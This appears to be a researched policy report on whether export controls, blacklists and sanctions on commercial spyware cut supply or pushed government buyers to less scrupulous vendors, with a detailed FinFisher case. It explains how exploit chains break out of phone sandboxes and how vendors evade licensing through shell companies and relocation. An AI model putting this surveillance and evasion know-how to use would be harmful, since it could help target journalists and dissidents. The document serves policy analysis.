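# Did export controls on spyware push buyers to worse vendors?

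## What spyware is, who sells it and how its sale is restricted

Spyware is software that someone secretly installs on a phone or computer to read, record or control it remotely. Most governments that use it buy it from vendors, private companies that sell it as a finished product, almost always to states. The best-known products are Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, and Predator, from Intellexa, an alliance of surveillance companies that Tal Dilian founded in 2019. Since 2013 governments have tried to restrict this trade through export licences, lists of approved buyer countries, a US trade blacklist, financial sanctions and limits on their own purchases. Whether these measures cut the supply of spyware or sent refused buyers to less scrupulous sellers depends a good deal on how a sale works and who has to obey each measure.

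The case for restricting spyware sales rests on whom the buyers have spied on. *Buying Spying* (2024), a survey of the industry by Google's Threat Analysis Group, includes interviews with some of the targets. Carlos Dada, director of the Salvadoran investigative news outlet El Faro, and 21 colleagues had Pegasus on their phones at various times between June 2020 and November 2021, in one reporter's case for 269 days. Dada says El Faro lost all its sources on the day it published the finding. In September 2023 researchers discovered that Predator had been used to target an Egyptian opposition politician who had announced a run for president. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Atlantic Council, cites press reports that name the French president as a target of Pegasus and the US Congress as a target of Predator. It also cautions that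 states harassed and killed their opponents long before spyware existed, and that the public evidence leans towards abuse because few governments have tried to show what legitimate police work spyware makes possible.

### From a flaw to a finished product

A phone runs each application in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other applications' data. To copy someone's messages unnoticed, spyware has to get out of the sandbox and gain "root", the highest level of privilege on the device. It does this with exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of flaws in other software. Phones now have enough layers of defence that an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits. One gets the device to run the attacker's code, often through the browser or a messaging app, another breaks out of the sandbox, and a further one raises the attacker's privileges to root. According to Google, a chain often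 includes three or four zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

A one-click chain works only if the target does something, such as open a link, while a zero-click chain needs no action from the target. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified a zero-click chain that NSO Group had built for iPhones. It began with a PDF file, disguised as a GIF image, sent through Apple's messaging service. A flaw in Apple's code for reading PDFs gave the attacker initial access, and the chain then deleted the file so that the owner never saw a message.

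Independent researchers who find software flaws can report them to the maker for a reward or sell them to people who will use them. Brokers buy exploits and resell them. Spyware vendors employ their own researchers and buy more exploits from brokers. NSO Group develops its own exploits. The Italian vendor Cy4Gate seems to rely on outsiders, since its spyware uses two separate exploit frameworks. The Spanish vendor Variston bought an Italian company that specialised in finding flaws.

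The vendor combines the exploit chain with an implant, which is the spyware itself, and a command-and-control server, which sends the implant orders and receives the data it collects. Cy4Gate's implant had at least 18 modules. Among other things, they recorded from the microphone and camera, tracked the phone's location, collected saved passwords and copied stored messages from Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram. The government customer chooses the target, writes the message that carries the lure and reads the results. Intermediaries can be involved at any of these steps. Protected AE, a company in the United Arab Emirates, combined Variston's exploit framework with its own spyware and offered the package either to a local broker or directly to a government.

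In a leaked offer, Intellexa asked €8 million for one-click infection of Android phones and iPhones. The price covered up to 100 infections, on ten devices at a time, and Intellexa's staff would come to install the system and train its users. Infecting phones with SIM cards from five more countries cost another €1.2 million. An implant that survived a restart of the phone cost another €3 million. Many customers do without one because it is easier to detect, and plan to infect the same phone again whenever they need to.

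### Why the buyer goes on needing the vendor

A phone can be reinfected only while every exploit in the chain still works. Once the maker of a phone or browser learns of a flaw and fixes it, the exploit for that flaw stops working on every device that installs the update, and the chain fails on those devices until someone replaces the exploit. Intellexa's €8 million price therefore included a year's maintenance, under which the customer would get a new exploit if a patch disabled one.

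In 2023 Google followed one such replacement. On 14 April it updated its Chrome browser to fix two flaws that Intellexa was using. For about 45 days Intellexa's customers had no working way in through Chrome, and their activity dipped. Intellexa released a new exploit at the end of May, but Google's analysts spotted it quickly, and an update on 5 June blocked it less than a week after its release.

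Patches take time to reach people. In December 2022 the same analysts found someone using Variston's tools against Samsung phones in the Emirates, with a chain of six flaws. Fixes for two of the six had already been published, one four months earlier and the other almost a year earlier. The attackers made their link open in Samsung's browser, which still ran on an older version of Chrome's code that lacked one fix, and Samsung had not yet passed on the other. So a buyer that loses its vendor probably does not lose all access at once. It loses access to up-to-date phones first and can still break into some phones that lack updates for a while. After that it needs new exploits, so anyone who can interrupt the supply has power over the buyer that a rifle seller does not have.

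### Who buys, and why they do not build their own

The buyers of spyware are police forces and intelligence services, in at least eighty countries by the count Roberts and colleagues use. Their older method was to require telephone companies to hand over customers' communications. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, trace the turn to spyware to the spread of internet messaging and end-to-end encryption, which governments have long said make the older method ineffective. Telephone companies cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, but anyone who controls the phone at either end can.

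Most states rely entirely on private companies for these tools. Larger states can make some of their own, but even rich governments buy part of what they use. This is largely because software companies keep patching the flaws that spyware exploits. A state that made its own spyware would need specialists to find new flaws in iPhones, Android and Chrome about as fast as others fixed the old ones, all for a fairly small number of targets. A vendor can spread that cost over many customers. It also takes much of the embarrassment when someone exposes the tool, which Google suspects makes governments more willing to use it. By March 2026, Google's analysts were describing vendors that covered an entire attack, from the exploits to the theft of the data, and that had brought zero-day exploits within reach of a wider set of customers (interview for Decipher's *Google*, 2026).

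### The five instruments and whom they bind

An **export licence** is a government's permission to sell a controlled item abroad. For spyware, the list of controlled items mostly comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-state agreement on which arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) need licences. Its members added tools for "intrusion software" in 2013. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, stresses that the arrangement covers only transfers, not how the product is made or used, and that it takes effect only through each member's own law. The controls therefore bind only exporters, and only those in states that have written the list into their law. The licensing office learns who the buyer is and what the buyer wants the product for, and it can refuse the sale or permit it with conditions on use. A licence may cover a single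 sale or, as a global authorisation, many countries at once.

Export controls do not cover every sale of spyware. They do not apply when a vendor sells to police in its own country, and the EU's rules require no licence to transfer spyware between member states. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and according to Korzak its own controls on intrusion software are similar but less strict. It is also unclear how the rules apply when customers use the software on the vendor's servers without receiving a copy.

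A government can decide in advance which countries its vendors may sell to, and Israel has kept such a **list of approved buyer countries**. The list binds the same companies as Israel's export licences, but it sorts buyers by country. Even a careful police force in an unlisted country cannot buy from them, while an abusive agency in a listed country faces only the ordinary licence review.

The US Commerce Department's **Entity List** restricts a vendor's suppliers. Anyone who wants to send US goods, software or technology to a foreign organisation on the list needs a licence. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reported that the department added NSO Group and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, in November 2021 with a "presumption of denial". This means that the department will refuse a licence unless the applicant can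 persuade it otherwise. At the same time, it listed two companies that supplied vendors, one from Russia and one from Singapore. The listing does not prohibit a vendor from selling spyware or a foreign ministry from buying it.

**Financial sanctions** go further. The US Treasury freezes the assets of the people and companies it names and forbids Americans, including banks, to deal with them. Between March and September 2024 it sanctioned people and companies tied to Intellexa, saying their spyware had targeted US citizens and officials. Writers often use "sanctions" for the Entity List as well. In February 2024 Google counted NSO Group, Candiru and Intellexa as sanctioned, although the United States had then only put them on the Entity List. The EU has used sanctions to ban or restrict exports of surveillance equipment to Iran, Syria, Myanmar, Venezuela, Belarus and Russia. Bromley and Maletta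 describe these measures as binding on companies in the EU.

A **purchase ban** binds only the government that adopts it. President Biden's executive order of March 2023 forbids federal agencies to use commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the United States or significant risks of improper use by foreigners. According to *Spy Games*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the ban can apply if the vendor supplies governments with a record of gross human rights violations, even if spyware played no part in them. Research and testing are exempt, and an agency can obtain a temporary waiver.

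The order allows some purchases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the vendor Paragon Solutions in 2024. The government halted the work that October to check whether it complied with the order. The digital rights group Access Now notes press reports that ICE lifted the halt in September 2025, with no public sign that anyone had finished the check. The contract has since ended, and Michigan Public (2026) could not establish whether ICE ever used the product. ICE's acting director has approved a spyware tool for use against drug traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations and, according to KETR (2026), certified that its use complied with the order.

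### One invented sale

Suppose a vendor in a Wassenaar state agrees to sell spyware to the interior ministry of a non-EU country with a record of jailing journalists. The vendor needs one more exploit for its chain and buys it from a broker abroad. The vendor runs its tests on American equipment, and the ministry pays in dollars.

| Stage of the sale | Instrument that can stop it | What has to be true |
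|---|---|---|
| The broker sends the vendor the exploit | Export licence, from the broker's government | That government counts exploits as controlled items, as some appear to, and refuses |
| The vendor asks to export the finished product | Export licence, from the vendor's government | Officials think the risk of repression too high |
| The same request | List of approved buyer countries | The vendor's government keeps a list and the ministry's country is not on it |
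| A US company ships the vendor servers and test phones | Entity List | The Commerce Department has listed the vendor |
| The ministry's dollars pass through a US bank | Financial sanctions | The Treasury has named the vendor or its owner |
| A patch breaks the chain and the vendor sends a new exploit | Export licence, Entity List or sanctions | The licence does not cover updates, or the vendor can no longer get what it needs to build them |
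| A US agency considers the same product | Purchase ban | The sale to the ministry counts against the vendor |

The purchase ban does not directly restrict the ministry's order. If it deters the sale at all, it does so because the vendor would lose a richer customer by selling to the ministry. Since 2015, Germany has controlled technical support for surveillance tools that a company has already exported.

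If the vendor moves its staff to a state that does not control spyware, its old government's licences and country list no longer apply. The Entity List and the sanctions still do, provided that US officials keep up with the company's new names and subsidiaries. If the vendor sells through a reseller in a third country, the first licensing office may see only the reseller's name unless it insists on knowing the final user. The ministry breaks no rule by trying to buy. Even if every measure in the table works and the sale collapses, the ministry still has its €8 million and its list of targets, and it can go to another vendor.

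## Three views of what the restrictions did, and how to tell them apart

People who know the spyware trade disagree about what the restrictions did. Israeli executives mostly say that a ministry refused spyware finds another vendor, one that is accountable to nobody. SIPRI researchers, rights groups and Biden administration officials say the restrictions made abusive vendors lose money, staff and customers. Critics at Washington think tanks and in the law journal Lawfare say many vendors evaded the rules by changing country or company name.

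### Displacement: the buyers went elsewhere

In November 2021, weeks after the United States put NSO Group on the Entity List, the Israeli business daily Globes argued in *Even if NSO goes, cyberattack is here to stay* that private companies will form wherever intelligence agencies want hacking tools. If NSO closed, "somebody else will take the lead".

Five months later, Israel's Defense Export Controls Agency (DECA), which licenses the country's vendors, had almost stopped approving sales outside a short list of democracies. Globes' *Export controls strangling Israel's cyberattack industry* reported that foreign companies had "stepped into the vacuum", and named Intellexa as one of them. Intellexa's customers included governments that DECA now refused, among them Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Oman. A senior executive told Globes that "within five minutes you can open a company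 abroad".

Calcalist's *Is Israeli spyware a dying sector?*, from April 2023, argued that buyers who switched vendors were moving to worse ones. It said dangerous technology was leaving the supervision of Israel's defence ministry, "however problematic", for countries with looser supervision or none, so customers could misuse it more widely. It also said Israeli vendors build their exported products so that customers cannot attack targets in Israel or the United States. Foreign competitors need not do the same. Two years later, a source in Israel Hayom's *How the US led to Israel's offensive cyber collapse* described Israeli specialists in Barcelona, Singapore, Cyprus, Malta and Dubai whose products were "sold indiscriminately without regulatory oversight".

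Almost all these sources are anonymous, and most wanted DECA to approve more sales. They also know far more about the engineers they lost than about the buyers. Intellexa's customer list is their best evidence about buyers, but a government on that list may have been buying from Intellexa before Israel blocked any sales to it. Not everyone in the industry agrees with them. One senior figure told Calcalist that the American pressure was welcome, that selling to dictatorships was wrong and that "the market is changing for the better".

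Concern for the Israeli industry does not always involve a claim about buyers. Feldman, a political scientist at Tel Aviv University, argues in *Targeting cyber companies damages more than business* that limits on the companies could weaken Israel's security and its appeal to other countries. That could be true even if no refused buyer ever found another vendor.

### Reduction: the vendors lost money, staff and customers

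Biden administration officials wanted to change what vendors found profitable. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Executive Order on Commercial Spyware* (2023), a senior official hoped that the purchase ban would "help spur reform in a largely unregulated and insufficiently controlled industry". A vendor that had lost the American market could try to win it back by cancelling the contracts that made its product a risk. The officials also applied the ban to American spyware, so that vendors would gain nothing by moving to the United States.

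Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, make the broadest claim for the restrictions. Bromley and Maletta write that export controls and sanctions "have yielded significant results". In a 2024 SIPRI commentary, Bromley called export controls the "most effective and actively utilized policy response" to the spread and misuse of surveillance tools. SIPRI (2026) says more cautiously, in a guide for governments, that controls can help states oversee the trade and prevent harmful transfers.

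Rights groups put more weight on measures against named companies and people. When the Treasury sanctioned people tied to Intellexa, Access Now's *Actions speak louder than words* applauded the move and called for more listings and visa bans. PBS's *U.S. rolls out visa restriction policy on people who misuse spyware* quoted Ron Deibert, who directs Citizen Lab, calling the American visa bans an "important step towards accountability". He reasoned that a spyware maker can avoid sanctions by changing its name, which its founder and staff cannot do as easily. SC Media's *US sanctions against Predator spyware prompt worry among spyware makers* relayed a former spyware worker's view that the sanctions on Tal Dilian should make others in the market reconsider.

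The most detailed testimony for this view comes from people who resent the measures. Industry sources told Israel Hayom that NSO and Candiru were "hemorrhaging both clients and personnel". By their account, the Entity List did limited direct damage, since losing easy access to American suppliers was not fatal. The stigma did more harm, as customers dropped the products and employees resigned. Employees also left the companies off their résumés because they feared arrest warrants, frozen assets or cancelled visas. Executives who want the measures lifted have a motive to exaggerate, but their account roughly matches what American officials were trying to achieve.

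All of this evidence concerns vendors. Bromley and Maletta write that the American measures are "widely credited" with a significant impact on the targeted companies, but the only source they cite is a news article about NSO. A vendor can lose half its customers without any of them losing access to spyware, if each has signed with another vendor.

### Porousness: the controls often did not bind

*Export Control is Not a Magic Bullet for Cyber Mercenaries* (DeSombre Bernsen, Lawfare, 2023) describes several ways vendors get around licensing. Some have described spyware as a "network traffic management system" and hoped that the licensing officer would not ask. Others export without applying, and others sell through a company abroad, as the Israeli vendor QuaDream did through a sister company in Cyprus. Vendors that mean to evade the rules can also relocate, so DeSombre Bernsen expects controls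 to most affect the few that want to comply, which are probably the ones that sell only to Western countries.

In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Feldstein and Kot (2023) found the same pattern inside the EU, where companies open offices in member states known for weak enforcement. They quote Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's inquiry into spyware, as saying that several companies moved their export departments to Europe, especially Cyprus, each time Israel tightened its licensing. Even SIPRI's Bromley and Maletta accept part of this, noting reports that the German vendor FinFisher moved its spyware work to states outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, although other companies stayed and complied.

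Fidler, a law professor who had supported export controls, wrote in *Sanctions for Spyware* (2024) that they "have largely failed to curb the commercial spyware market". Governments spent years arguing over how to define the controlled technology. American rules do not count using software over the cloud as exporting it. Greece, Spain, Hungary and Poland also undercut the Western case by using spyware on domestic opponents while belonging to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Fidler wants the United States to use the Magnitsky Act, which lets it freeze the assets of human rights abusers and those who materially assist them.

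The Atlantic Council's researchers also look beyond export licensing. Roberts and colleagues describe vendors sustained by an increasingly varied set of government customers despite "scattered regulatory efforts". *Markets Matter* (2024), from the council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), asks for more attention to the individuals and investors behind the companies. Sanctions can also be evaded. A senior American official said in September 2024 that Intellexa had moved money around and kept selling Predator through other holding companies, according to The Record's *US hits Intellexa spyware maker with more sanctions*.

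Most of these critics are discussing export licences and view the Entity List more favourably. Feldstein and Kot credit it with driving NSO to the verge of bankruptcy. DeSombre Bernsen calls the NSO listing "in some senses" a "huge success", but warns that listing companies one at a time becomes "whack-a-mole" because founders regroup under new names. So the reduction view could be right about American listings and the porousness view about European licences.

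### Buyers, vendors and engineers

People in this debate use "displacement", or words like it, for three different events: a buyer changing vendor, a vendor changing country, and an engineer changing employer. It is clearer to use the word only for buyers and to call the other two relocation and staff loss, because the three have different effects on the people governments spy on.

A vendor can relocate without displacing any buyers. If it moves its sales office from Tel Aviv to Limassol and keeps serving the same interior ministries, the licence has failed to restrict its sales, as the porousness view holds, and the vendor may have escaped whatever supervision it had. Intellexa dates from 2019, so Israel's cut to its country list in early 2022 did not drive it abroad, though Israel's older licensing rules may have been a reason to set up elsewhere.

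Staff losses affect buyers more slowly and less certainly. People who are good at finding software flaws are scarce enough that a few departures matter. A former Israeli intelligence official told Israel Hayom that the country has perhaps a few dozen, and Calcalist's sources said that one could earn up to a million dollars a year abroad. Calcalist reported that Candiru had lost 12 of its 30 researchers, most of them to foreign companies. But an engineer who leaves Candiru helps a ministry that was refused spyware only if the new employer sells to such ministries. Some of the same sources complained that dozens of new hacking companies had appeared in the United States, and a researcher who joined one of those would be working in a country that restricts the trade.

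The same sale can be read as displacement or as porousness. Feldstein and Kot cite a report that a company controlled by Dilian sold phone-interception equipment through a Cypriot subsidiary to Bangladesh, which was not on Israel's approved list. If Dilian is considered an Israeli seller, the list was porous, and Israel should pursue its citizens abroad or press Cyprus to enforce its rules. If Intellexa is considered a foreign competitor, the list bound only the vendors that stayed in Israel and sent Bangladesh to another one. Relaxing the list might then bring some buyers back under supervision, along with the abuses that supervision previously allowed.

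### When replacement makes things worse

Suppose a restriction causes vendors to refuse S buyers. Each buyer would have done an average harm of h₁ with the old vendor's product over some period, counting all the targets and what happened to them. A share d of these buyers, the replacement share, finds another vendor, and each does an average harm of h₂ with the new product over the same period. The remaining buyers do no harm.

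Without the restriction the harm would have been S × h₁. With it, the harm is S × d × h₂. The change is therefore

S × (d × h₂ − h₁)

and harm rises only if d is greater than h₁/h₂.

In an invented example, 20 buyers are refused, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1.5, so a buyer does 50% more harm with its new vendor. Without the restriction, total harm is 20. The break-even share is 1/1.5, or two thirds.

| Refused buyers that find another vendor | Replacement share d | Harm with the restriction | Change |
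|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 12 | −8 |
| 13 | 0.65 | 19.5 | −0.5 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 21 | +1 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 22.5 | +2.5 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 30 | +10 |

With these numbers, a restriction that sends eight buyers to worse vendors still cuts harm by 40 per cent. Even a long list of governments that switched to Predator would therefore not show whether the restrictions reduced harm, without a count of the governments that were refused spyware and did not switch.

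The break-even share also depends heavily on how much worse the new vendors are. If they are three times as harmful, one replacement in three is enough to cancel the benefit. If they are exactly as harmful as the old ones, the restriction cannot raise harm, and at worst it achieves nothing. Feldstein and Kot raise the possibility that the new tools are weaker, writing that if regulation forced countries like Egypt or the UAE to buy "more rudimentary spyware from boutique operators, this would be a beneficial outcome". In that case h₂ would be below h₁, and harm would fall even if every refused buyer found a replacement. The displacement view therefore requires both worse vendors and a high enough replacement share.

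An estimate of h₂ that ignores which buyers switched can make new vendors look worse than they are, because the buyers that find a replacement may be the ones that do the most harm. Suppose that ten of the 20 buyers would each have done harm of 1.6 and the other ten 0.4, for an average of 1. If only the ten worst find new vendors, and they behave as before, the average among them is 1.6. Comparing 1.6 with 1 would suggest that the new vendors are more dangerous, even though total harm has dropped from 20 to 16. A fair comparison would use the same buyers under each vendor.

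### What the formula leaves out

Some governments never apply, perhaps because they know that their country is off the list or that a vendor has become an embarrassment. S counts only refusals, so it leaves these governments out. In the example with 15 replacements, including three deterred buyers that would each have done harm of 1 would turn a rise of 2.5 into a fall of 0.5.

Delay also reduces harm. A buyer needs time to find a new vendor, negotiate a contract, install the system and train its operators. If the 15 replacements in the example each took six months out of a two-year period, they would do harm for only three quarters of that time, and total harm would be about 16.9, less than the original 20. But a buyer that already uses two vendors loses no time. Feldstein and Kot cite Citizen Lab's finding that operators in Egypt had Pegasus and Predator on one opposition politician's phone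 at the same time. A higher price would also tend to reduce harm if a ministry could then afford fewer infections, though a rich state might pay the extra.

Losing the power to cut off a buyer has the opposite effect. An accountable vendor, meaning one that some authority can license, inspect, sue or cut off, can be made to cut off a customer. h₁ should therefore measure what the buyer would have done had the sale gone ahead, allowing for the chance that someone would have stopped it partway through. A buyer's record with a vendor that never disconnected anyone is a fair guide only if nobody would ever have forced a cutoff. Israel does use its power over vendors, though not always to protect the people their customers spy on. According to Feldstein and Kot, it kept Estonia from using Pegasus against Russian targets, reportedly to avoid a quarrel with Moscow.

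Replacement can also affect people outside the 20, because the fees that refused buyers pay a new vendor fund its research, and engineers who join it may help it sell to governments that the old vendors never served. The formula also leaves out legitimate police work. DeSombre Bernsen points out that spyware helped in the arrest of the drug cartel leader El Chapo. A restriction that denies spyware to a careful police force has a drawback even if total harm falls.

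### Where the views part

The three views give different answers to four factual questions.

| Question | Displacement | Reduction | Porousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the controls bind? | Yes, on the supervised vendors | Yes, and listings bound hardest | Often not, especially licences |
| Where did refused buyers go? | To vendors under looser supervision | Some got nothing, or got it later | Often to the same people under another company name |
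| Were the new vendors worse? | Yes | Its holders seldom discuss it | Some were the old ones renamed, others cruder |
| Did total use change? | Little, since demand did not shrink | It fell, or grew less than it would have | Little, since supply went on |

The easiest question to check is whether the controls stopped any sales, since licence denials, lost contracts and layoffs leave some record. If a control never stopped a sale, S is zero and there is nothing for the formula to measure. Finding where the buyers went requires knowing when each government was refused and when it first used the new product, and few governments publish either date. Judging whether the new vendors were worse means comparing how vendors choose customers, what they do after an abuse and how well their products work, since a careless vendor with weak exploits may do less damage than a careful one with strong exploits.

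Total spyware use would seem to be the most direct test, but researchers see only the infections they detect. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group that studies West Asia and North Africa, reports no indication that governments are using spyware less often. It also stresses that vendors hide their clients and corporate identities, and it traced NSO through at least five layers of holding companies. Even a perfect count showing flat use could not distinguish displacement from porousness, because both predict it. And if demand was growing anyway, use could rise while the restrictions were working, so researchers would have to compare the count with an estimate of what governments would have bought without the restrictions.

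## Did the Wassenaar rules stop any sales?

Licensing officials refused some spyware exports after 2013. In 2017 alone, EU governments turned down 13 applications under the entry that covers spyware. It is harder to tell whether the intended buyers obtained spyware anyway. The history of the German vendor FinFisher suggests that some sales went ahead without a licence.

### What the 2013 entry covers

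The Wassenaar members added spyware to their control list in December 2013, after proposals from France and the United Kingdom. (Bromley and Maletta give 2012 at one point, but that was the year of a separate entry for devices that imitate phone masts.) The Export Compliance Training Institute traces the proposals to campaigners' concern that repressive governments were spying on dissidents and reporters. The members' official reason, however, was that such tools "may be detrimental to international and regional security and stability". Bromley (2017) explains in *Export Controls, Human Security and Cyber-Surveillance Technology* that it is unclear whether the arrangement's mandate allows members to list goods on human rights grounds.

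Some spyware already needed a licence before 2013 because many of these products use strong encryption, which the arrangement had controlled since the 1990s. The 2013 entry added a test based on what the product is for.

*Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reproduces the text, which defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Spyware implants and many exploits fit this definition.

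The members did not control intrusion software itself, however. They controlled three things around it:

- systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software (item 4.A.5 on the list)
- software specially designed for the same jobs (4.D.4)
- technology, meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software (4.E.1.c)

A vendor therefore needs a licence for the console that builds and sends the implant and for the server that controls it, but not for the copy on a target's phone. If the list covered that copy, an antivirus company that sent a captured sample to a colleague abroad would be exporting a controlled item. On a strict reading, a journalist who crossed a border with an infected phone would be too.

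People involved in the negotiations told Just Security, an online law journal, that they wanted to curb trade in the commercial systems that spread and run intrusion software. They did not mean to restrict malware or exploits themselves, which security researchers often use for legitimate work. Access Now blamed some of the later confusion on the rules defining intrusion software separately from the items they controlled. Someone who read only the definition could easily conclude that every exploit needed a licence.

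### The dispute with security researchers

Security researchers attack systems to protect them. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks, use tools that generate and deliver software that evades detection and takes control of machines. A researcher who finds a flaw often sends the software's maker a working exploit as proof. Because item 4.E.1.c covered know-how for developing intrusion software, a researcher in London who emailed that proof to California might have needed an export licence. A server that defenders use to study infected machines might count as equipment for "communication with" intrusion software.

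Critics made these points in 2014, and some wanted to replace the concept with "exfiltration software", which would have tied the control to taking data off a device. According to Bromley, others thought the text would do little harm if governments applied it properly.

The argument intensified in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) published a draft rule to put the entry into American law. Bromley writes that the draft appeared to confirm some of the researchers' fears. In joint comments that July, the digital rights group EFF (2015) and its co-signatories asked the bureau to give non-governmental users broad permission to export and to focus licensing on human rights. They also wanted the know-how item to apply only to transfers to governments or for military or police purposes. That change would have exempted most researchers but still covered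 the trade the proposal was meant to control, because vendors sell almost only to governments.

The United States shelved the draft and asked the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate. In 2016 the members agreed only to minor changes. In December 2017 they made three larger ones, according to a later summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The phrase "command and control" replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software. The members also exempted know-how that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and products designed to provide software updates.

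The United States adopted the amended text in 2021, nearly eight years after the original entry. The law firm WSGR described its purpose as keeping malicious tools out of certain countries of concern without hindering the response to security flaws. An exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports" lets companies send items for legitimate defensive work to most destinations without applying for a licence.

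The researchers had a good case about the wording, but the evidence that it stopped much of their work is weaker. EU governments applied the unamended wording from January 2015, and over the next three years issued between 7 and 25 licences a year under the intrusion-software entry, to vendors and security companies together. That is a small burden for a whole continent's industry. But the count omits any researcher who kept quiet about a flaw because the rules seemed risky. The 2017 exemptions also did not explicitly cover penetration-testing tools or exploits, and according to Bromley and Maletta, some governments appear to use the entry to control advanced examples of both.

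The vague wording also delayed the control in the United States, which had no intrusion-software entry in its own rules for almost eight years, although Wassenaar members are supposed to adopt the list. The delay probably let through little finished spyware, since Bromley and Maletta's 2025 survey found only one American company making it. The delay mattered more for exploits and know-how.

### What the EU's licence figures show

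The EU copied the entry into its own list in December 2014, and exporters have needed licences under it since January 2015. Bromley and Maletta compiled the figures that the European Commission has published since then. In the table, "other surveillance tools" means phone interceptors and systems that monitor internet traffic.

| Year | Licences for intrusion-software systems | Licences for other surveillance tools | Denials, all surveillance items |
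|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | 108 | not available |
| 2016 | 25 | 114 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 176 | 34 |
| 2018 | 13 | 147 | not available |
| 2019 | 8 | 36 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 27 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 97 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 (applications) | 232 (applications) | 37 |

Only the 2017 denials are broken down by product. That year EU governments granted 16 licences for intrusion-software systems and refused 13, or 45 per cent. For phone interceptors they granted 168 and refused 20, or about 11 per cent. Officials seem to have treated spyware much more strictly than other surveillance equipment, at least in that year. In 2019 EU governments issued 81 denials, compared with the 44 licences in the table, but the Commission did not publish how many of the denials concerned spyware.

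The controls blocked some sales, so S, the number of refused buyers in the earlier formula, was above zero. It is hard to tell from the figures how large S was. One ministry might account for several of the 13 refusals if it tried more than one vendor. The licences include an unknown number of penetration-testing tools and exploits. The Commission does not name the buyers, so nobody can check whether a refused government later bought from another vendor. The figures are also incomplete, since only 14 member states supplied surveillance data for 2022.

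The number of licences does not equal the number of sales. Germany has issued individual licences for intrusion software, while Italy has used global ones, each covering multiple shipments to several destinations over several years. One Italian licence could therefore cover more deliveries than all the licences another country issues in a year.

A licence did not guarantee that the buyer would use the technology carefully. Bromley cites figures that journalists obtained from 17 EU states for the period from the start of 2014 to early 2017. Those states granted 317 licences for phone interceptors, internet monitoring and intrusion software, and refused 14. About 30 per cent of the licences were for countries that the think tank Freedom House rated "not free".

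The biggest gap is sales for which nobody sought a licence. A vendor that expects a refusal can drop the deal, export from another country or ship the product anyway. FinFisher's owners and managers appear to have tried all three, although the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### FinFisher

FinFisher began as a product of Gamma Group, a British company with a subsidiary in Munich. Its main component, FinSpy, gives the operator control of a computer or phone. According to the *Criminal complaint* (2019) by GFF, a German civil liberties group, the government of Bahrain used it against lawyers, journalists, activists and opposition leaders from 2010 to 2012. Martin Münch, who then ran Gamma's German sales company, denied exporting to Bahrain, but internal documents published in 2014 showed that the company had done business with its government since 2010.

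In June 2012 Gamma asked the British government whether it needed a licence to export FinFisher, and officials said it did. Gamma never applied for one, according to Privacy International's *Surveillance companies ditch Switzerland, but further action needed*. By September 2013 it had applied for export licences in Switzerland. Privacy International urged Swiss members of parliament to reject any application that raised human rights concerns, and the government suspended its decisions while it reviewed the trade. By early 2014 companies had begun to withdraw their applications. The Swiss licensing authority confirmed, in a reply that IFEX published, that the applicants had withdrawn every request to export internet-monitoring technology. Industry sources told a Swiss newspaper that Gamma was among the applicants. Some of the withdrawn requests were for trojans (software like FinSpy), but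 it is not known whether FinFisher was one of them.

Neither Britain nor Switzerland refused Gamma an export licence, so its retreat from both countries would not appear in a count of refusals. In 2015 Switzerland adopted a rule that made refusal easier. It requires officials to reject an export if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the buyer will use it for repression, according to Privacy International's *Swiss moves to curb surveillance exports an example to the EU*.

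Several writers treat FinFisher as a vendor that fled the Wassenaar system. Bromley and Maletta cite the Privacy International article and a 2015 Swiss newspaper story for its reported move to states outside the arrangement. In the article, Privacy International predicts that companies leaving Switzerland will look for another base and lists Gamma offices in Lebanon, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore that may have existed only on paper, but it does not describe such a move. The timing also weakens the claim that the Wassenaar entry caused the move. Gamma was already looking for a friendlier licensing office before the members adopted the entry, and it tried Switzerland, which is itself a member. The Swiss review looks like a more direct cause.

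Much of the business stayed in Munich anyway. In autumn 2013, weeks before the Wassenaar vote, two of Gamma's German companies changed their names to FinFisher Labs and FinFisher GmbH. Privacy International found that FinFisher now seemed legally separate from Gamma, but the two had shared a stand at a Paris arms fair that year. A FinSpy developer owned part of another company, Raedarius M8. According to the German broadcaster DW, a Munich lawyer whose office was also FinFisher's postal address managed the other shares.

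#### The Turkish contract

From January 2015, FinFisher needed a German licence to sell FinSpy outside the EU. In June 2019, the German government told parliament that it had not granted any licences for such software since the rule took effect. That would mean there had been no legal sales outside the EU, but current versions of FinSpy kept appearing in countries such as Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey, according to ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations*. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, was one of the four groups, including GFF, that filed the 2019 complaint.

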